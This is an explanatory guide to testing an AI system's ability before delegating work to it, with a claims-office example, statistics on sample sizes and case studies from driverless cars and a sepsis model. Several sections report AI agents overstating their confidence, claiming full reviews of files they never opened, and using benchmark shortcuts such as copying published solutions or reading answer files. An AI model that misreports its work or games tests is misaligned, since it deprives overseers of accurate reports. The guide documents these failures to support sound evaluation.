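# Checking whether an AI system can do the work before delegating to it: evidence beyond its own report

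## Why a system's account of its own ability is not enough

A delegation decision is the choice to give all or part of a defined piece of work to an AI system instead of people. The principal is the person or organisation that makes the decision and bears its results. Suppose an insurer's claims office wants to hand its routine claims (cracked windscreens, lost luggage, minor water damage) to a language model. The office already uses such a model as an adviser, so the simplest step is to describe the work and ask the model whether it could take over. The model answers that it could settle most of these claims accurately and would pass the unusual ones to staff.

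That answer is a self-report, meaning anything an AI system says about its ability, its chance of success or the quality of work it has done. The answer may be true, but the office cannot tell from the words alone, because a model that settles claims badly can give the same answer. The office therefore also needs independent evidence, meaning evidence of performance whose errors do not come from the same source as those in the self-report.

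Five checks can supply evidence beyond a system's own report. A held-out test uses tasks that the system has not seen in training or tuning and whose answers it cannot access. A head-to-head trial compares the system with human workers on the same kind of work, using the same measure. A pilot deployment uses the system for a limited share of the real work for a limited time. A log audit examines a sample of recorded cases to see how the work was actually done. In a second-model review, another AI model judges the first system's work.

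The office can ask the system for a self-report at three points. Before the work, the system can forecast how likely it is to settle a given claim correctly. During the work, it can update that forecast as it reads the file. Afterwards, it can report that it has settled the claim and checked the documents.

A numerical self-report can be wrong in its level or in its ranking. Overconfidence is an error of level, measured as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. If a model estimates its chances of success at 95% on luggage claims and 85% on water damage, but gets 75% and 50% right, it is overconfident but ranks the two types correctly. Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure. Random estimates score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

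### Forecasts with money at stake

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave 1,140 Python programming tasks to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model stated, as a percentage, how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, after a warning that a wrong "yes" would lead to a very serious mistake. Separately, it attempted the task. Every model's average forecast was higher than the share of tasks it solved, though most models ranked the tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so a principal who pays for a stronger model does not necessarily get a more accurate forecast.

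In the second experiment, the model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. It earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing one, and earned nothing for declining an offer. Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models that came out later. They ran all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the offers at every position were solvable. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average $0.50 per offer.

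The models could see their earlier offers and results and were instructed to treat a past failure as a sign of overconfidence, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing throughout. Where profits grew, most of the gain came from declining more offers, and the models' ranking of tasks improved only a little.

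Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models had forecast badly or chosen badly. An offer with a chance *p* of success is worth *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1, or $(2*p* − 1), so a contractor who is indifferent to risk accepts whenever *p* exceeds 50%. For each model they looked for a threshold, which could shift with the profit so far, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Such thresholds fitted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, accepting and declining must be equally attractive, which gives an equation for the value *u* that the model's choices placed on a profit of *w* dollars:

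*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Solving it step by step gave a value that rose with profit for every model, as rational choice requires. The curves also showed risk aversion, since the models accepted only at better than even odds. Their choices were sensible given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. A contractor that puts its chances at 80% expects to earn 60 cents on an offer, but if it succeeds only half the time, it earns nothing on average. The claims office might use a common safeguard and instruct the model to take only claims it is sure to settle correctly. The model could follow that instruction and still take far too many.

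In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls (commands run on a computer) per task. After every call, they gave a new estimate of their chance of success. These estimates mostly did not improve as the work went on. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. For four of the ten models, estimates made after finishing separated solved tasks from failed ones significantly better than estimates made after the first step. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so the two groups were easiest to tell apart early on.

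The study is limited to models released by late 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in the first two experiments because a reasoning model could have solved a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. In the third experiment, they left reasoning on for four models, which did no better than the others. The study also had no human comparison group, so it does not show that people would have forecast more accurately.

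### Measurements on 2026 models

Later studies have found that most newer models also tend to be overoptimistic, with at least one exception. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of success before, during and after work on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model made each estimate. The table compares the average estimates with the actual success rate, in percent.

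| Model | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After the work | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

The estimates in the middle columns fell by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop is little evidence of growing realism. These estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. The estimate rose again at the end, when the second copy saw finished, plausible code without the steps that had led to it. Forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than these final reviews did (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex), though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

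In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own success with their results on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, forecast 13 points too high on one set and 15 on the other. Two small models, which a firm might run on its own machines to save money, forecast 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both put their chances at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Someone who saw only those two forecasts would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other.

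*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100, without access to the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 mostly scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, but on one program Opus 5 and Sol both estimated around 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. A principal therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed number of points. The right correction differs between models and between tasks, and finding it requires the tests that the self-report was meant to replace.

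Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* evaluates 15 agents, including recent additions GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service dialogues and general assistant tasks. In recent models, stated confidence matches average accuracy noticeably better than before, but the ability to tell which tasks will fail has not improved consistently and has in some cases got worse. AUROC, which measures that ability, ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80%, has one of the two lowest values. In the claims office, such a system would correctly report that it gets one claim in five wrong but could barely identify which ones.

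The best result for self-report comes from a different kind of work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, most of them by searching the web, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The AUROC of these figures was at most 0.60 halfway through but averaged 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to changes of direction. Agents often drop one line of search for another, so an early estimate describes a path they later abandon. Search agents may also have an advantage that the coding agents lacked. By the end they have often found a page that confirms the answer, while a coding agent cannot see the tests that will decide whether its patch works. Routine claims probably contain both situations. An agent can check a policy number against the register, but it has no page to look up to confirm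 that the damage fits the customer's story.

### Claims of finished work

AI systems often claim success without giving a number, in statements such as "I reviewed all the documents", which can be false even when the verdict on the case is right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked such statements against the record of what each agent had opened. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed collections of files in five scenarios across 1,140 runs. By the study's lenient standard, a file counted as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the record. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the reader, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%).

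Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates do not carry over directly to other work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading and developed them mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus. But an insurance claims file with a policy, an invoice, photographs and three letters is the same kind of material as the files in the study.

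The same fault occurs at different rates in other settings. *CodeActionBench* (2026) checked the success claims of robot-control agents against an independent verifier and found that the agents claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts, depending on the agent. Of the false statements catalogued in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% overstate what the work achieved. In one case, an agent reported that it had merged some changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. It had done all of this, but it had pushed to a branch that the request did not use, so the customer still did not have the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failed delegation, 10.3% of the accounts concern agents that misdescribed their own actions.

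### Using self-report to decide what to test

Self-report still has some value. Its ranking is usually better than chance, and it is available for every task, including those too rare for the office ever to collect enough cases for a proper test. It also takes little time or money. Each run of the first two experiments by Barkan and colleagues took half an hour or less on a laptop, with the models running on their suppliers' servers, and an after-the-fact review in the study by Kaddour and colleagues cost $0.23 a task.

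Models can rank ordinary exam questions in this way as well. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models 250 groups of four multiple-choice questions and had them sort each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. They defined the true order by whether the model answered correctly and, after that, by how much text it needed. The larger models put around 70% of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones around 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning models did no better than the rest. Ezra and colleagues explain the modest scores by a limit in how these systems work: a language model cannot run itself on a question inside its own head, so to speak, and look at the result. It has to estimate its behaviour from the outside. (If an agent has tools to try the task first, the outcome of the attempt is a small test.)

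A self-report is therefore best used to decide what to test first. The claims office can take some closed claims of each type, have the model estimate its chance of success on each one, and start testing with the types that get the highest estimates. Staff can keep handling the types with low estimates for now. Kaddour and colleagues found that only 11% of the estimates on solved tasks were below 30%, so this rule would have set aside little work that the models could do. The high estimates need checking, since 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or more. Testing a few random claims of every type is also wise, in case the ranking is wrong.

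Training can improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents that learned from their real successes and failures raised the AUROC of their first estimate from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The improved estimates are still far from good enough to decide individual cases, and this training requires someone to measure the outcomes first.

### What makes evidence independent

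Independence has three parts, and a piece of evidence can have one without the others.

A model's forecast of its own performance draws on the task description and on what the model learned in training about similar tasks. Rewording the question or asking for a longer explanation draws on the same material. The result of an actual attempt, checked against a known correct answer, adds information that neither the model nor whoever is delegating the task had before.

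Sources of evidence should also make different errors. Two judges can look at separate material and still go wrong on the same cases, and then their agreement proves little. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models, made by three competing companies, to forecast whether a task would succeed, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Shared errors are the main weakness of second-model review. People make errors too. They misjudge how much they gain from working with AI, so an enthusiastic report from staff who tried the system can't replace measured results.

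Finally, the evidence should come from a source with no stake in the answer. Training can give a language model something like a stake. If the people or programs that graded its work gave better marks to reports that sounded complete than to reports that admitted a gap, the model has learned to sound complete. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the false claims they found, though they haven't tested it, and they note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its earlier model o3. The supplier has a more obvious stake because it wants to sell the system, and so does a manager who has already promised savings to the board. None of these interests affected the claims office's own archive, which records last year's claims and their outcomes from before anyone had proposed the system.

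## Deciding what the evidence must show before any test is run

The claims office can take test cases from its archive, but it should set a pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose the model settles 93% of a sample of old claims correctly. A manager who has promised savings will call that good enough, a sceptical colleague will call it a failure, and they will have no agreed standard for deciding who is right. The office can avoid this by writing down five things in advance: the exact work the model would do, what its performance will be compared with, how quality will be measured, the acceptable error rate and the result that would stop the handover.

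A usable description of the work is more specific than "routine claims." It lists the claims covered (say, lost luggage under $1,000), the steps (reading the file, deciding, paying, writing to the customer) and the version of the model, with its instructions and tools. The version matters because results from one release are weaker evidence about the next. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, pools all its software releases in its published crash figures because dividing the miles among them would leave too little data on each. The pooled figures describe the service's whole record and are only indirect evidence about the software now on the road.

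The office can compare the AI system with its present staff, the best staff, or staff who use the system as an assistant. Comparing it with present staff shows whether customers would be better off than they are now. The performance of the best staff shows what training and better hiring could achieve instead. If the system does better than people working alone but worse than people working with it, the office should buy the system and keep its staff. The results of published trials against human workers also depend on which human baseline was chosen.

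Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, including drunk and tired ones, because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but the company doesn't know how many miles they drive. One insurance study that Waymo reports did include a stricter comparison, and the result changed little. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Location matters much more. By Waymo's benchmarks, people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so comparing a fleet with drivers in the wrong city could overstate or understate its relative crash rate by a factor of more than three. The claims office would make the same mistake if it gave the model the simple claims and compared its error rate with that of staff who kept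 the hard ones.

The measure of quality has to catch the same errors whether the AI system or a person does the work. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, explains that driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave around half of their crashes unreported. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. An office that checks every decision by the model but counts a staff error only when a customer complains will make the model look worse than it is.

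A comparison can also mislead when the two figures use different units. Waymo points out that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If someone compares a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers will look almost twice as dangerous.

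### The break-even success rate

The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the principal gains when the system gets a case right and *L* what it loses when the system gets one wrong, each compared with leaving the case to staff who would have got it right. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, handing over the case is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when

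*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Barkan and colleagues cast models as contractors that stood to gain or lose $1, so the break-even success rate was 50%. Office work rarely has such even stakes. Suppose a model saves $20 of staff time on each claim, and a wrong settlement costs $200 to put right. A success gains $20, while a failure loses $180 because the office still saves the $20. The break-even rate is therefore 180/200, or 90%.

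The $200 estimate applies only if the office can undo its mistake by reopening the claim, paying what it owes and apologising. But it will rarely recover money paid to a fraudster, and a family that can't afford to dry out its house after a wrong refusal may end up with mould in the walls. If the average error costs $2,000 because much of the damage is permanent, *L* is $1,980 and the break-even rate rises to 99%, so the office can tolerate one failure in a hundred instead of one in ten.

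The rule above treats every dollar alike, so it understates the chance of success needed when a loss would threaten the principal's survival. Suppose a firm with $300,000 in reserve would gain $100,000 from a good handover and lose $200,000 from a bad one. By the simple rule, it needs a 66.7% chance of success. If it cares about proportional changes in its reserves, which economists model with a logarithm, the required chance rises to ln(300/100) / ln(400/100), or 79%. With only $200,000 in reserve, the loss would wipe the firm out, and on the same model only certain success would justify the handover.

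A full handover can be hard to reverse. If an office has dismissed its experienced staff and then discovers a fault, the errors go on costing money while it recruits replacements. An office can delay a handover and still go ahead later, so it should ask for stronger evidence before a full handover than before a trial on part of the work.

So far the staff have made no mistakes. If their error rate is *s*, the system's is *a*, each error costs *C* and each handed-over case saves *S*, then handing over pays when *S* + (*s* − *a*)*C* is positive, or

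*a* < *s* + *S*/*C*

With staff errors at 4%, a saving of $20 and errors that cost $2,000, the limit on the model's error rate is 4% + 1% = 5%. The required success rate falls from 99% to 95% because staff make errors too. The formula assumes that staff and model errors cost the same on average. If the model makes stranger mistakes than people do, such as paying the same claim forty times, the formula should use a separate, higher *C* for the model.

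### What a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. For example, suppose that handing a whole programme of work to an AI system gains $100,000 if the system is good enough and loses $200,000 if it isn't. If the principal thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good enough, handing over now has an expected value of 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $200,000 = −$20,000. Without evidence, the principal therefore keeps its staff and gains nothing.

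The principal could ask the system whether it can do the work. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being good, and that 95% of good systems and 90% of bad ones answer yes. The chance that the system is good and answers yes is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%, and the chance that it is bad and answers yes is 0.4 × 0.90 = 36%. A system that answers yes is therefore good in 57 of 93 cases, or 61.3%, which is below the break-even rate of 66.7%. If it answers no, the chance that it is good falls to 3 in 7, or 43%. The principal keeps its staff either way, so the self-report doesn't affect the decision.

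A test that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones pass would change the decision. The chance that the system is good and passes is 0.6 × 0.90 = 54%, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.4 × 0.20 = 8%. After a pass, the chance that the system is good is 54/62, or 87%, so the principal hands over the work. After a fail, that chance is 6/38, or 16%, so the staff keep the work. Handing over the work only after a pass is worth 0.54 × $100,000 − 0.08 × $200,000 = $38,000. Since the principal would otherwise gain nothing, it should pay up to $38,000 for the test.

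| Result | Good system | Bad system | Chance the system is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: yes | 57% | 36% | 61% | Keep staff |
| Self-report: no | 3% | 4% | 43% | Keep staff |
| Test: pass | 54% | 8% | 87% | Hand over |
| Test: fail | 6% | 32% | 16% | Keep staff |

A perfect test would be worth $60,000. The real test loses $16,000 of that by passing bad systems and $6,000 by rejecting good ones. A second check could recover some of this loss, depending on how much its errors overlap with the first test's.

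The principal can also do the calculation in odds. The odds that the system is good start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and delegating requires odds of at least 2, the ratio of the loss to the gain. A positive result must therefore be at least 2/1.5, or 1.33, times as common among good systems as among bad ones. That ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, for the self-report and 4.5 for the test. If a bad handover lost $700,000, even the test would be worth nothing, because the break-even rate would be 87.5%, just above the probability that a system is good after it passes.

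The share of bad systems that pass a test depends largely on the test's size. If good systems get 2% of claims wrong and bad ones 8%, a test on 50 random claims that allows up to two errors passes 92% of the good systems and 23% of the bad ones. In this example, that test is worth about $37,000. A test on 100 claims that allows up to four errors passes 95% of the good systems and 9% of the bad ones, and is worth about $50,000. Checking the extra 50 claims is worthwhile if it costs less than $12,500 in staff time.

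### How many cases a test needs

The simplest calculation applies when a system makes no errors in a test. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the principal can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 cases and 0.1% after 3,000.

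The road vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 contains the same rule in a general form. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance to drive without a failure as −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *A* is the highest acceptable failure rate and *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system that only just fails to meet it. The routes must also include the situations that could cause trouble, just as a test on luggage claims, even one without errors, is not evidence that a system can handle water damage claims.

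If a failure occurs, the tester should not keep adding cases until the results look better, because this raises the chance of a false pass above *α*. Starting again without changing the system has the same effect. A model that fails on 1% of claims has about a 5% chance of processing 300 without a failure, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. An office that expects an occasional error should allow for it before testing begins. A test that permits one failure needs about 4.7/*f* cases instead of 3/*f*, or roughly 470 claims for a limit of 1%.

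Comparing two error rates takes far more cases, because chance affects both. Let the staff's rate be *p*₁ and the system's *p*₂. With the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real one), each side needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For rates of 4% and 5%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0475 = 0.0859 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives roughly 6,700 claims for the staff and as many for the model. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it nearly quadruples the number.

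All these numbers assume independent cases. If the office runs 30 claims through the model ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 claims. The repeats show how consistent the model is, but if its result on each claim never changes, 300 results without a failure limit the failure rate on new claims to about 10%, not 1%. Similar cases cause a milder version of this problem. When cases come in groups of *m* whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* cases are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 3,000 water-damage claims from 60 storms, 50 from each, and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9 and the sample is equivalent to about 510 independent claims.

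### Testing whether a system is not much worse

The office may be able to accept a system that makes more errors than its staff. If the system saves $20 per claim and each error costs $2,000, its error rate can be up to one percentage point higher than the staff's. A non-inferiority test checks whether the difference is within an acceptable margin. The office sets that margin first, then calculates a confidence interval for the system's error rate minus the staff's. The system passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

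Showing that the model's error rate is within a set margin of the staff's differs from finding "no significant difference", which a small trial can produce for almost any system. If the model and the staff each get 4% of 200 claims wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their error rates still extends almost four points in either direction. The model's error rate could be nearly twice the staff's, so the result would not meet a one-point margin.

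The table gives approximate sample sizes, with 95% confidence throughout and 80% power for the comparisons.

| What the office wants to show | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5%, with no failures in the test | 60 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures in the test | 300 |
| A difference between 4% and 8% | 550 on each side |
| A difference between 4% and 5% | 6,700 on each side |
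| A difference between 4% and 4.5% | 25,500 on each side |
| No more than one point worse, if both rates are really 4% | 6,000 on each side |
| No more than one point worse, if staff are at 4% and the model at 3% | 1,300 on each side |

The last two rows show that a non-inferiority test needs nearly as many cases as an ordinary comparison if the system only matches the staff, but far fewer if the system is better.

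The margin should come from the costs, as the one point did here, because a manager who picks it after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets. Margins can also add up. If the office accepts a model at 5% and next year uses that model as the baseline for a cheaper one, a second one-point margin allows 6%. Keeping the original staff's 4% as the baseline prevents this.

The stopping rule can then be short. The claims office might decide that staff keep the work if the interval reaches one point after the planned number of claims, and that the trial ends at once if the model wrongly pays out more than $50,000 on any claim.

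### A bar that testing alone cannot reach

For very rare failures, a principal can need more cases than it could ever collect. The classic example is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

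That is the easiest version of the task. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to show with 80% power that they are better. For a 5% improvement, the distance was 215 billion miles. They noted that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if the cars were in fact better than people. They also treated the human death rate as fixed, though it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, and a rate that keeps falling requires still more driving. The rate has since stopped falling, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

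Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In February, Apollo Go in China announced more than 118 million driverless miles, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

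Waymo has driven close to 275 million miles, but not without a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died, Understanding AI reports. The calculation counts every death, regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for a service on city streets. Waymo itself says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths.

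Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These are the supplier's own figures, though it publishes the data behind them. The independent study by IIHS, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their rates.

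Because the improvement was so large, showing it took far fewer miles than expected. Kalra and Paddock estimated that confirming a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Results for small subgroups remain uncertain. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and its website shows a 100% reduction for both. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate in Los Angeles, after 67 million miles, is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, after only 8.6 million miles, the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

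Nearly all of this evidence arrived after the cars had begun to carry passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's central claim that test driving could not prove the cars safe before release has held up. They recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios, pilot studies and rules that change as results come in. Waymo decides on each release through a formal safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains). In one of its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can cover rare events in days, but the reliability of its results depends on how accurately it models the behavior of people and cars.

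Waiting for proof can also cause harm. Waymo cites later RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument applies only if the cars are at least slightly safer, and a slight advantage takes the most miles to prove.

The claims office faces a smaller version of the problem if it fears a disaster that might occur once in 100,000 claims. Ruling out a higher rate would take 300,000 claims without a disaster, or 15 years at 20,000 claims a year. The office would do better to change the work it hands over. If staff approve every refusal and every payment above $5,000, they can prevent most of the irreversible losses, and the break-even rate moves back towards a level that a few hundred old claims can test.

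## Testing the system on tasks it has not seen

The office tests the model on closed claims drawn at random. It removes everything that shows how each claim ended and has experts decide the correct answers. It then runs the model on each claim several times, with the tools the model would use in live work, and reports the error rate with an uncertainty interval. This puts no customer at risk. Each step is meant to prevent a particular kind of misleading result, and researchers have measured how large several of these errors can be.

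### Drawing the cases

The test cases should come from the office's own work, because a supplier's figures describe performance on the supplier's cases. The American health-software company Epic reported AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

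In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had reworked the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The records probably reflected what the doctors already suspected, so the model looked most accurate when its warning was least useful. A closed insurance claim can mislead in the same way if the file includes notes that staff added after making up their minds.

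Drawing claims at random stops anyone from choosing tidy or memorable ones, but a plain random sample contains few rare ones. If 2% of claims are awkward (a disputed signature, or a policy that changed halfway through a trip), a sample of 300 will include about six. The office can instead draw 240 ordinary claims and 60 awkward ones, each group at random, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all claims. If the model gets 2% of the ordinary claims and 30% of the awkward ones wrong, its error rate on the office's actual mix is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 2.6%. The unweighted figure would be 7.6%. The 30% error rate on awkward claims also suggests that staff should keep handling them.

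The claims should also date from after the model's training cut-off, which the supplier publishes for most models. A private archive is safer than the public web, but the model's training data may still include the claims if someone tuned it on the archive or if the supplier trains on its customers' files. Recent claims that have already closed tend to be the simple ones, so the office can take all the claims opened in a given month and wait until nearly all of them have closed.

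Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks that Barkan and colleagues used. The tasks come from public code projects, whose fixes are the reference answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

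GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't name, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

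A model with tools can look up an answer it never memorised. For a luggage claim, the answer may be in the settlement letter, the payment register or a colleague's email. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, checked 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts. They counted a run only if the record showed that the test allowed a shortcut and that the resulting score overstated the ability being tested. In most cases the agent had used the shortcut deliberately, but they also counted faults in the scoring software, such as full marks for an invalid submission.

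The share of such runs ranged from 0% to 67.0%, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure is the share among passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. In most of the affected runs, the system had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the rest.

These percentages don't rank the benchmarks fairly. For five of them, Shao and colleagues examined only runs that already looked suspicious, and four of the five sets with no shortcuts were internal test suites. In a hand-checked sample, their language-model detector was right 29 of the 31 times it reported copying, but it missed 9 of the 38 real cases.

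Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how models' scores change when shortcuts are blocked. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once it could no longer access the web or the projects' later history. Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. A stronger model can therefore need tighter restrictions during testing than the model it replaces.

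Estimates of how often models take such shortcuts vary widely. Jain concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, but Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in only 10.8% of the suspicious runs they examined on the same benchmark. The estimates probably differ because the test environments left different shortcuts open and the auditors counted different things. The drop in score after the environment is sealed is more useful for deciding whether to delegate.

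Even careful testers can leave gaps that help an agent find the answers. Princeton's team found three in its own set-up for GAIA, the general assistant tasks in its reliability tracker. The agent could open a folder containing a file with the correct answers, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. When the research institute Epoch AI runs the software repair tasks, it closes comparable routes by blocking network access and deleting all project history after the date of the problem, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

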